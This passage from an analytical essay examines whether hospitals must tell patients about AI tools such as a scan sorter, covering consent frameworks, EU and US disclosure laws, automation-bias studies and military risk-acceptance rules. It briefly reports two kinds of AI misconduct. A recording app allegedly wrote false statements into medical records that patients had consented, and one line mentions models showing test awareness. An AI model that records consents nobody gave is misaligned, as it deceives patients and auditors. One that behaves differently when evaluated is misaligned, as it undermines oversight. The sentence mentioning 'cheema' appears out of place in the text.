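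Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, goes further and rejects a general duty to disclose. He is unconvinced by the four usual arguments for it, which appeal to risk, patients' rights, materiality and autonomy. He also worries that mandatory disclosure could harm patients by letting hospitals and suppliers avoid accountability on the grounds that the patient was told. That is a good objection to treating disclosure as a transfer of responsibility, but a hospital can tell patients about a system and remain fully answerable for it.

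Some writers hold that opaque systems undermine consent even when they are accurate, because neither doctor nor patient can see why the software reached its result. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* (Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025) argues in reply that hospitals should judge such systems by the risk of using them, not by how easily people can interpret them. A hospital would check the technical evidence, look for ways the system might fail in its clinics, and weigh harms against benefits. To score a harm, it would multiply probability by severity and by the uncertainty about both, so that poor evidence makes a system count as riskier. The result determines whether doctors may use the system as standard care, as an innovation or only as an experiment, with closer oversight at each step.

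This reply is persuasive for the sorter. Knowing how often the sorter wrongly moves an image down the list is much more useful to a patient than knowing which features of the image moved it. The reply is weaker for treatment recommendations. Cohen's opening example is a man with prostate cancer whose doctor, following an AI system, recommends surgery that may leave him impotent and incontinent. If the system gives survival more weight than he would, he can't learn that from its error rate. He needs to know the reasoning behind the recommendation to disagree with it. Allen and colleagues leave the need for consent as a separate question at the end of their procedure, so a low risk score is not enough to decide what patients should be told.

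### Ask, tell or neither

Hospitals need a rule they can apply to dozens of systems. Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed one in the medical journal JAMA in September 2025. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) quotes the surveys they started from, in which 60% of US adults expected to feel uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI, and 63% strongly wanted to be told when AI was used in their care.

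Patients can want to know how AI is used in their care without wanting to refuse it. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues, 2026) surveyed members of patient advisory councils in one American hospital network. On a five-point scale, they strongly supported telling all patients how AI is used (4.48) but were close to neutral on letting patients opt out (3.33). The 21 respondents were a small group, almost all white and mostly graduates, but their answers suggest that many patients would be content to be told about AI use without being asked for formal consent.

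Mello, Char and Xu's framework has such a middle category. The framework covers only tools whose output a person oversees, and a hospital applies it in three steps. Mello's teaching slides, *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, break these steps down further.

1. Judge the risk of physical harm, from the risk the tool poses, the likelihood that its errors will reach patients and the severity of the harm they could do.
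2. Judge whether patients have a meaningful opportunity to act on the information, either by opting out or by changing their behaviour in ways that serve their interests.
3. Ask for consent if both answers are high, notify patients if only one is, and do neither if both are low.

The sorter's risk of physical harm is not low, because some of its wrong downgrades (up to 200 a year) will get past the evening check, and the delay could be fatal for a few patients. The hospital does not let patients keep a first-come place, but a patient who knew about the sorter could act on that information by telephoning if no result came within a day, or by returning if her breathing got worse.

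Applied mechanically, the framework gives two high scores, which would mean that the hospital should ask for consent to something the patient cannot refuse. This happens because the framework treats opting out and changing one's behaviour as equivalent. Patients who could change their behaviour have a reason to be told, but they can consent only if they can also opt out. Notification is therefore the sensible outcome for the sorter. The table lists the sorter alongside two other tools and assumes that a member of staff checks the output of each.

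| Tool | Risk of physical harm | What the patient can do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that screens for depression before a therapy appointment | High, if it misses a suicidal patient | Ask to speak to a person instead | Consent |
| Scan sorter | High, if it delays an urgent scan | Chase a late result, but not opt out | Notification |
| Program that predicts missed appointments so that clerks can ring the patients | Low | Very little | Neither |

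Mello also lists what to disclose: that the hospital uses an AI tool, what the tool does, roughly how it works and what the clinician's role is, why the hospital believes it improves care, how the hospital monitors its performance, and what choice the patient has. The list does not include an error rate, so a patient could be told all six things about the sorter without learning how often it fails.

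### Objections to the framework

The sharpest criticism comes from Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down*, which finds three unsafe assumptions in the framework. One is that human reviewers will catch the software's errors. Mello, Char and Xu rely on this when they judge the remaining risk, but they concede that review can be less effective when reviewers are overworked or defer too much to the software.

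The sorter's risk to patients depends heavily on how many wrong downgrades the evening check catches. If the hospital assumes that the check catches 95% of them, it will expect at most 10 a year to get through, and the board might call the risk low and tell patients nothing. If the check catches only a third, up to 133 get through. A catch rate that low is plausible. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients and on average missed two-thirds of the faulty ones. Checking a list of scans is a different job, so the hospital should measure its own catch rate, for instance by planting known urgent scans at the bottom of the list.

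The critique also objects to using patients as checkers. Mello, Char and Xu suggest that a daughter who knows that AI wrote her mother's nursing summary might look it up, spot a mistake and alert the nurse. Elsewhere they worry that a hospital stay already overloads patients with information. The critique calls these claims contradictory, but they are compatible if hospitals disclose only a few tools. Some useful responses also require no medical expertise. For example, a daughter may not recognise a wrong dose, but she will know that her mother is allergic to penicillin.

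The third assumption is that hospitals can assess the risks, and the criticism of this assumption is the hardest to answer. In a 2025 survey that the critique cites, only 8% of healthcare organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks. A hospital that cannot measure a tool's errors will be tempted to put it in the category that requires no action. One remedy would be to reverse the default, so that a hospital may choose "neither" only after measuring the error rate and how often staff catch errors. *Consent All the Way Down* instead favours moving evaluation from patients to competent intermediaries acting for them, but acknowledges that healthcare does not yet have such bodies.

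In the framework's defence, disclosure can leave patients worse off. Mello, Char and Xu cite evidence that patients found AI-drafted messages more empathetic than doctors' own, but rated the same messages significantly lower once they knew that AI was involved. If people reject a better service because they know it involves AI, a consent rule will oblige clinicians to give them a worse one. This problem may grow. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in JAMA predicts that where AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone, human correction is likely to worsen its performance. A patient who insisted on a doctor, or on a doctor checking the AI, would then be choosing worse care.

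The critique accepts the tradeoff but argues that the evidence comes from particular uses, such as messages and reading mammograms, and cannot justify silence about other uses. The defence also conflicts with *Montgomery*, where the obstetrician withheld information because she expected it to lead women to a choice she thought bad for them, and the court rejected that reason. Patients are entitled to make choices their doctors consider worse. The defence is therefore weak where a patient has a real choice about her treatment, but stronger for background tools, where telling her that AI is involved may alarm her without giving her anything to decide.

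### Refusing the AI

Consent is voluntary only if a patient can refuse and still receive care. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of law and ethics, recommends that clinicians respect a refusal of AI where a clinically reasonable alternative exists, without unjustified delay or inferior care. A doctor can easily do this when a patient refuses an AI note-taker, by typing the notes instead. Doing the same for a patient who refuses the sorter may be impossible, because the alternative is the old queue, which the hospital replaced because it was slow.

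Clinicians also resist letting patients choose among clinical tools. In a focus group reported in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, one participant asked whether surgeons must seek permission for each type of suture, and whether a patient who refuses one type should get another that the surgeon thinks is wrong. The comparison works for tools that serve a purpose the patient has already agreed to, but not for a chatbot that asks about suicidal thoughts, because many people would reasonably care whether a person is listening.

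Patients often have a choice in name only. Spector-Bagdady and London describe "front-door consent", in which a clinic presents a long form on arrival and the patient must accept all of it or go elsewhere. Adding a line about AI to such a form satisfies the institution's rules but gives the patient no more control. Neither patients nor clinicians can typically opt out of some systems, such as sepsis alerts built into the medical record.

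The problem is most severe where refusing the AI means going without care. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where health services use X-ray software because radiologists are scarce, and can run it in remote places with no trained reader on site. In an early validation study there, the software scored 0.84 on a standard measure of accuracy, meaning it would rate a patient with tuberculosis as more suspicious than one without 84% of the time. According to the paper, nobody tells patients that software has read their X-ray or how often it errs, and they have no formal way to ask for a human check. The paper draws on published sources and contains no interviews with patients.

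The paper proposes that every such system should have a route to human review, and that health services should confirm this before they buy. In a district without a radiologist, that could mean sending the image to a distant city and waiting. The delay may be acceptable when the software has found nothing and the patient feels well, but less so when she is coughing blood. Her agreement carries some weight, since the clinic did not deprive her of a radiologist, but the stronger reason to tell her that the software misses some cases is that she is then more likely to come back if her cough persists.

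### When the record states a consent that nobody gave

Some American lawsuits concern patients who could easily have refused if anyone had asked them. De Marco (2025), in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, reported a proposed class action against a San Diego health system that began using Abridge, an app that records consultations and drafts the doctor's notes, in April 2025. According to the complaint, Sharp did not tell patients about the recording or let them opt out, although California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before it is recorded.

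The complaint also alleges that the app added statements to medical records saying that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented". The plaintiff, Jose Saucedo, said he learned of the recording only when he read the notes of his July appointment. According to the suit, the clinic apologised when he contacted it and told him that the file could stay on the supplier's servers for about a month. The complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. These remain allegations, and Sharp declined to comment on pending litigation.

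The case was still open in spring 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*. That May, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) listed it beside a similar Californian suit. Other suits over the same app have followed. Patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court on 8 April 2026, TechTarget reported. In November 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) described a suit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law, and *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) described one against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, which allegedly let the supplier use recordings to improve its products.

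EMARKETER notes that Abridge's own website offers clinicians scripts for obtaining consent. If the allegations against Sharp are true, nobody read a script to the patients, but the record contained a statement that somebody had. That would be Faden and Beauchamp's second kind of consent without the first, because the paperwork would be in order but no patient would have authorised anything. An audit of the records would miss this failure because every record would look correct. A hospital can guard against it by barring its software from writing consent statements and requiring the clinician to enter them after the patient has answered.

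### Risks that fall on other patients

Recording law has a simple solution for other people in the room. In California, everyone in a confidential conversation must consent to being recorded, so a patient cannot consent on behalf of the daughter who came with her. If the daughter objects, the doctor turns off the recording app. That solution is not available for people in a queue.

If the hospital asked all its patients about the sorter and one in ten refused, about 20,000 scans a year would stay in order of arrival. About 18,000 of those would be routine, so urgent scans from patients who agreed to AI sorting would wait longer than those patients had agreed to. The hospital could avoid this by putting scans from patients who refused at the back of the queue, but that would penalise refusal, and the other patients' consent would no longer be free.

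Unanimous agreement would solve the problem in principle. If every patient understood the whole arrangement and agreed to it, including the chance that another person's false alarm would delay her own scan, each would have accepted her own share of the risk. No hospital will achieve that, because some patients arrive unconscious, some are small children, and some will refuse. The arrangement also puts people at risk who are not patients. If the software misses a man's tuberculosis, he may go home and infect his family, whom no clinic has asked for consent.

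Spector-Bagdady and London quote the legal scholar Peter Schuck's principle that the right to decide for oneself is more robust the more private the choice and the less directly it affects others. They contrast private choices with matters such as sterile practice in the operating theatre, where hospitals should listen to patients' preferences but cannot decide by those preferences alone. The order of a shared queue is similar to sterile practice in this respect. To justify it, the hospital needs evidence that the sorter is safe and treats the patients it delays fairly, even if all of those patients have signed a consent form.

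## What people must be told about AI, and whether being told informs them

A hospital that needs nobody's permission to use an AI system may still have to tell people about it. The company that supplies an AI system for sorting scans tells the hospital how well it works, and the hospital tells its patients whatever the law or its own policy requires. Most of the detail never reaches patients. As of December 2026, a patient can often find out that a hospital uses AI, but none of the main disclosure laws entitles her to learn how often the AI fails.

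### What suppliers tell operators

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rule. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the supplier of a high-risk system must provide instructions that state the system's purpose, how accurate an operator can expect it to be, what could lower that accuracy, and any foreseeable use or misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The instructions must also explain how people should oversee the system and, "when appropriate", how it performs for particular groups.

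That covers much of what a reliability statement should contain, but Article 13 does not mention the size of the test. A supplier could write "finds 99% of urgent scans" after missing 1 of 100 urgent scans or 100 of 10,000. With 95% confidence, the true miss rate could be as high as 4.7% in the first case and about 1.2% in the second. The words "when appropriate" also leave the supplier some room to say nothing about post-surgical patients. A hospital can get both pieces of information by asking for the raw counts before it signs a contract.

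Article 13 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which would normally include the scan sorter. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by the time of the update.

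If a supplier puts a sorter on the market before August 2028, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires suppliers to list residual risks in their instructions, along with anything patients should be told about those risks, so a hospital buying a sorter today can ask for that list.

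Suppliers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, make most of their public disclosures in system cards. These grew out of *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), in which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short record of each model's intended uses and its test results for different groups. Some of this disclosure is now compulsory. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required suppliers of general-purpose models to describe capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a transparency report with each new model.

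An operator who assumes that a newer model will make fewer factual mistakes can learn otherwise from its system card. OpenAI's April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini reported that o3 gave false answers to 33% of a set of questions about people and o4-mini to 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1.

An operator could not have learned from o3's system card how often the model would misstate a dose in a discharge letter, because nobody had tested that. Developers also choose which tests to run and report, and system cards now often exceed a hundred pages. The cards are most useful for ruling models out and deciding what to test locally.

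### What operators tell the people affected

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, operators that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it is being used on them. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. Neither duty requires operators or employers to disclose the system's error rate. For Annex III systems, both duties start in December 2027.

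The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights. An accompanying recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, so the right may not apply when a tool only advises.

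Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus did not postpone it. But it covers only systems that Annex III makes high-risk, and the rules for classifying those systems do not apply until December 2027. Until then, an operator has a plausible argument for refusing a request under Article 86.

Article 50 does apply, and the European Commission explained it in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Suppliers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. *Art. 50 AI Act*, on ai-act-law.eu, makes an exception where this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Operators who use software to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits must inform the people exposed to it, but may do so by written notice, icon or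 announcement, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency*.

National and state laws go further in some respects. Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, gives patients a right to know that AI is used in their care. Under California's AB 3030, in effect since January 2025, messages about a patient's clinical information that a clinic produces with generative AI must include a notice that AI produced them and instructions for reaching a human. In Texas, SB 1188 requires health workers to disclose any use of AI for diagnosis and to review the records the AI produces, as *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* notes. A second Texas law, HB 149, in effect since January 2026, requires providers to tell patients about AI used in relation to their treatment no later than the day treatment begins, except in emergencies.

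| Duty | Applies in December 2026? | Reveals that AI is used | Reveals how often it fails | Reveals what the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 (supplier to operator) | No, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Yes, as expected accuracy | Yes, how to oversee the system |
| AI Act, Article 26 (operator to people subject to decisions) | No, from December 2027 | Yes | No | No |
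| AI Act, Article 50 (chatbots, emotion recognition) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 (explanation on request) | On paper, with little effect before December 2027 | Yes | No | Partly, by supplying grounds for a challenge |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| California, AB 3030 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, how to reach a person |
| Texas, SB 1188 and HB 149 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

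Several of these laws do not cover the patient in the scan queue. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, lists direct communication with a person as one condition of the chatbot rule, and she never talks to the sorter. The sorter is probably high-risk as a medical device rather than under Annex III, so Articles 26 and 86 would not give her a notice or an explanation even after 2027. Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients, so a sorter in an emergency department might qualify. AB 3030 does not apply because the sorter writes no messages. She would have a right to know about the sorter in Milan and probably in Houston, but in Los Angeles or Munich the hospital might not have to tell her.

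AB 3030 also lets a clinic leave out the notice if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. The law treats that review as a substitute for telling the patient, but the doctors in the experiment on AI-drafted replies missed two-thirds of the faulty ones. The review may therefore give patients little protection in place of the notice.

### What patients do with the information

Surveys show that most patients want to be told about AI, but it is much less clear what they do afterwards. *Informed Consent in AI-Augmented Dentistry and Dental Research* (Mihut, Cristache and colleagues, 2026) found 2,624 records and kept the 30 that were relevant. Most of these were conceptual or regulatory and gave little evidence about outcomes for patients. Stanford Law School found almost no measurements of how often patients opt out when a hospital lets them.

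The amount of detail people are given seems to affect whether they consent. Katharine Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, asked 103 patients about software that records consultations and drafts the notes. About 82% would consent after a basic description, but the share dropped to about 55% when they were told more about the AI, the storage of data and the companies involved. The sample is small, but roughly a quarter of these patients would apparently have agreed to something they would refuse if they knew more. A clinic that wants high consent rates therefore has a reason to keep its notice short.

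*Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 men with localised prostate cancer at a Belgian hospital about a hypothetical tool that would help decide whether a man needed a biopsy. Of these, 45.1% were willing to use it, 45.1% were uncertain and 9.8% were unwilling. Among the 28 who were hesitant or unwilling, 52% were highly concerned about losing human contact and 48% about accountability and errors. Telling patients the tool's error rate would address only part of the concern about accountability and errors, and would not address the concern about human contact.

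In follow-up interviews and focus groups with 16 patients, some wanted more information so that they could take part in the decision, and others preferred to leave it to their doctor. A single compulsory notice will suit only one of these groups, but a short notice with an easy way to ask for more suits both, as long as whoever answers questions knows the figures.

### Labels and trust

Patients may rate a message only slightly lower when they learn that AI wrote it. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Joanna Cavalier and colleagues (2025) asked 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system to rate replies to hypothetical medical questions. Respondents preferred the AI's replies to the doctors' by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Telling them that AI had written a reply reduced their satisfaction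 by about 0.1 points.

Labels have also influenced how people judge medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde (2024) ran two online experiments with 2,280 people. Everyone read the same kinds of advice, attributed to a doctor, an AI system or a doctor using AI. People found the advice less reliable and less empathetic under either AI label than when it was attributed to a doctor alone, so hospitals may not reassure patients by stressing human oversight of AI.

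Disclosing AI use also reduces trust in the person who discloses it. In *The transparency dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) report thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less when he disclosed using AI for grading, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Different wordings did not prevent the loss of trust, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. But trust fell even further when someone else revealed the person's AI use.

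If a hospital tells patients about its sorter and a rival keeps quiet about using one, patients may trust the rival more until someone exposes it. A legal duty to disclose removes the advantage of silence, but Schilke and Reimann's evidence suggests it would not restore patients' trust.

Lower trust is harmful only if the earlier trust was deserved. A patient who wrongly assumed that a specialist ranked her scan should revise her opinion of the arrangement, but she cannot tell from a bare label whether to trust it more or less. The label "We use AI" could describe a well-tested sorter or an untested one, so it may lower her trust in both equally. Most of these experiments also used imagined situations, and a patient who has known her doctor for years may react less strongly than a stranger reading a vignette.

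### Operators who rely too much on AI

Operators receive far more information than patients but can still misjudge an AI system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence or one's own judgment should have overruled it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

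Training does not reliably stop people from following an AI's bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's answers critically, so they knew as much about the general risk as any warning label could have taught them. Each doctor worked through six cases with recommendations from a language model. One group's recommendations were sound, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment.

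Explanations are a popular remedy, but they did little in the largest of these experiments. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 American clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% unaided and fell by 11 percentage points when they were helped by a deliberately biased model. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, which should have exposed the bias, accuracy was still 9 points below the unaided level. The difference between the two drops could have been due to chance.

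Some results are better. Emely Rosbach and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, found that 28 pathology experts abandoned a correct first estimate for wrong AI advice in about 7% of cases. The experts had recorded their own estimates before seeing the AI's, which may explain part of the difference, but the task was also different.

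The hospital could borrow that design for its evening check. A radiologist who skims the bottom of the list knows that the sorter rated every scan there as routine, and this may make her less likely to see a clot. If the hospital mixed those scans with others and hid the sorter's ranking, she would have to judge each one without that hint, and she would need enough time to do so. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* warns that a nominal power to override a system is not enough when staffing, time pressure or the interface makes critical review unrealistic.

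Even when a supplier accurately describes a system's error rate and the hospital's board understands it, both can misjudge how much harm uncaught errors will cause, because people who over-rely on the system may miss its mistakes.

### Four places where a notice fails

Drawing on research into privacy notices, Stanford Law School identifies four stages at which a notice can fail. People have to read it, understand it, evaluate what it means for them and then act. The notice is useless to anyone who fails at any one of these stages.

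Few people read the disclosures they are given. Carnegie Mellon researchers calculated in 2008 that reading every privacy policy an average American encounters would take about 30 working days a year. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms that required them to give up their first-born child as payment. A hospital patient may read more carefully than a student joining a website, but she may also be frightened or in pain, and her care could involve dozens of AI tools.

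Research participants often have a poor understanding of what they are agreeing to, even when researchers must explain it in person. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies. About 76% of participants understood that they could leave the trial, but only 55% could name at least one risk, and 52% understood that their treatment would be chosen at random. People who read notices about AI start with even less understanding. In Koshmanova's survey, 49% of the men reported little or no familiarity with AI, and nearly a quarter were unsure whether it had already been used in their own diagnosis.

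Patients lack the expertise to evaluate what they are told about an AI tool, and professionals may lack it too. A patient who reads that the sorter wrongly downgrades at most 1 scan in 1,000 cannot judge whether the test was fair or whether the radiologists catch its mistakes. One of the Belgian radiologists complained that such software never indicates when it has no reliable answer. If he can't tell when the tool is unreliable, a leaflet won't enable his patient to tell.

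People cannot act if they have no way to opt out, as with the sorter's queue. Even people who have rights seldom use them. Years after California's privacy law took effect, Americans have made little use of their rights under it, although this may partly reflect indifference.

Some patients drop out at each step between reading a notice and using it, and these losses multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all patients read a notice, 60% of those understand it, half of those can evaluate it, and half of those can do something useful with it. The notice then works for 7.5% of patients. Rewriting it so that every reader understood it would raise the figure only to 12.5%, which helps explain why plainer language alone so often disappoints.

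### Remedies for bad notices

**Short labels** have the best evidence, though it comes from drugs, not AI. *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, 2009) reports two trials that replaced part of drug advertisements with a small table of benefits and side effects. In one trial, with 231 participants, 68% of those who saw the table chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw the ordinary advertisements.

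Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, propose something similar for AI: a one-sentence disclosure, a 30-second "AI Fact Label" on the system's purpose and limits, and a link to a longer explanation. They have not tried it on patients. Their sample wording, that a system is 97% accurate overall but may be less reliable for patients over 75, shows how easily a label can go wrong. It would give a 78-year-old patient reason to worry without telling her how much less reliable the system might be.

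The drug table worked because readers could compare two drugs. A label for the sorter should also give a comparison. It might state that urgent scans used to wait 20 hours on average and now wait 3, but that up to 1 in 100 waits up to three days longer than it should. The patient still could not choose her queue, but she would know why the hospital had changed it and when to chase a late result.

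**Asking people to explain back** what they have heard exposes misunderstandings that a signed form would not reveal. Li and colleagues propose asking patients to describe in their own words what the AI adds and where its limits lie. The measured benefit is modest. In *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010), Aaron Fink and colleagues randomised 575 patients at American veterans' hospitals. Those who repeated the information back scored about 71% for comprehension, against 68% for the rest. Adding one minute of this to each of the hospital's 200,000 yearly scans would occupy about two full-time staff. That time is better spent on tools that patients can refuse, such as the chatbot that screens for depression.

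Giving frequencies instead of percentages helps most when a figure depends on which group a person is in. Suppose the sorter has the worst miss rate consistent with its clean test, and also raises some false alarms. Of 1,000 scans, 100 are urgent, and the sorter flags 99 of them and wrongly rates 1 as routine. Of the 900 routine scans, it wrongly flags 50 and correctly leaves 850 at the bottom. Of the 851 patients whose scans are at the bottom, 1 has an urgent scan (about 0.1%). Of the 100 patients with urgent scans, 1 has a scan at the bottom (1%). People readily confuse these two figures when they see only the percentages.

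*Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs, 2017) combined 35 papers on problems of this type. About 4% of people solved them when the numbers were given as probabilities and 24% when they were given as frequencies, so about three-quarters still got them wrong. The advantage disappears for simpler facts. *Communicating Data About the Benefits and Harms of Treatment* (Woloshin and Schwartz, 2011) tested formats on 2,944 adults and found that percentages conveyed the chances of benefit and harm slightly better than frequencies did.

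**Expert intermediaries** could take over evaluation, the stage that the other remedies barely address. Stanford Law School favours them but leaves their cost, liability and regulation unresolved. For example, ten hospitals that use the same sorter could fund an independent group to test each version on their archived scans, including those of post-surgical patients. The group would need the power to publish results its funders disliked, because otherwise it would soon become another source of reassurance rather than evaluation.

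An intermediary can determine how often a system fails, but it has no special knowledge of what a given patient cares about. It would work well for an AI that sorts patients in a queue, since patients mostly want the same thing from a queue. For a man deciding whether to risk impotence for a longer life, an intermediary could check the AI's survival estimates, but he would have to decide whether the longer life is worth the risk.

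### What disclosure does for people who never read it

A notice can protect a patient who never reads it if somebody else does. Very few users are likely to have read Anthropic's figure on test awareness, but cheema did and could object to what it left out. Under the amended AI Act, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the documentation they need, in accessible language and machine-readable form, from the authorities that supervise AI products. A patient who suspects that a sorter disadvantages people like her could go to such a body without understanding the statistics herself.

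Disclosure also lets people contest decisions. A patient who doesn't know about the sorter has no reason to ask whether it delayed her scan, but if she knows, she or her lawyer can request the log for that day. The patient who sued Sharp HealthCare could challenge the entry in his notes because he could see it. A notice can serve this purpose even if it doesn't improve anyone's decision in advance, but it must name the system and version and remain available where the patient can find it later.

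Whether publicity makes suppliers improve their products is harder to establish. The standard success story is Los Angeles County, which decided in 1998 to make restaurants display hygiene grades. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the data. They found that the decline largely reflected an earlier salmonella outbreak, and saw no evidence that the grades had reduced illness.

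AI companies have responded unevenly to public scrutiny. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. The researchers revised some criteria in between, so the fall may overstate the decline in disclosure, but the early gains clearly did not last.

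Most patients cannot change hospitals over a scan sorter the way a diner can change restaurants over a grade, so the pressure on the sorter's supplier has to come from hospitals that can buy a different one. Hospitals can compare products only if suppliers publish miss rates for the same kind of scan, with the number of scans tested. A hospital that publishes its own results therefore helps the next buyer even if none of its patients read them.

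## Who may sign for a remaining risk: defence, space and civil agencies

Even when a hospital informs its patients well, someone there must decide whether the scan sorter is safe enough to switch on. That could be the head of radiology, the finance director or the whole board. Armed forces and space agencies wrote rules long ago for who makes such decisions, because their equipment sometimes kills the people who work with it. The US military's rules are the most explicit. They sort each remaining risk into one of four levels and specify the rank of the official who may accept risks at each level.

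### From hazard to risk level

The procedure comes from a standard called MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). A catalogue entry, GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists an amended edition of September 2023 as the current one. The standard has eight steps:

1. Write down how the project will manage hazards and who will accept the risks.
2. Identify the hazards over the system's whole life, including hazards to the public, and log them in a tracking system.
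3. Rate the severity and probability of each possible accident, and read the risk level from a matrix.
4. List measures that could reduce the risk.
5. Choose measures and carry them out.
6. Check that they work.
7. Have the right official accept whatever risk remains, before exposing anyone to it.
8. Keep watching for new or larger risks once the system is in use.

Suppose the US Air Force buys 600 self-driving fuel trucks to run between depots and airfields, each carrying one crew member to look after the load. One hazard is that the steering software misclassifies a flooded ditch as road and rolls the truck, which could kill the crew member.

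The standard has four categories of severity. "Catastrophic" covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put three or more people in hospital. "Marginal" covers injuries that lead to at least one lost working day, and "Negligible" covers those that lead to none. The rollover is Catastrophic. That is the highest category, so a truck that could kill one person gets the same rating as an airliner that could kill 300.

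Engineers then choose one of six probability levels. Under the standard, numbers are preferable where representative data exist. Otherwise, engineers may use verbal descriptions, such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item" for Remote. In an appendix of example figures, Occasional runs from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100, Remote runs from 1 in a million up to 1 in 1,000, and Improbable is anything lower. Engineers may use the sixth level, Eliminated, only when the hazard no longer exists, and training, warnings or protective equipment cannot justify it.

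If the engineers put the chance of a fatal rollover at 1 in 2,000 over a truck's service life, the probability is Remote. The matrix then gives the risk level:

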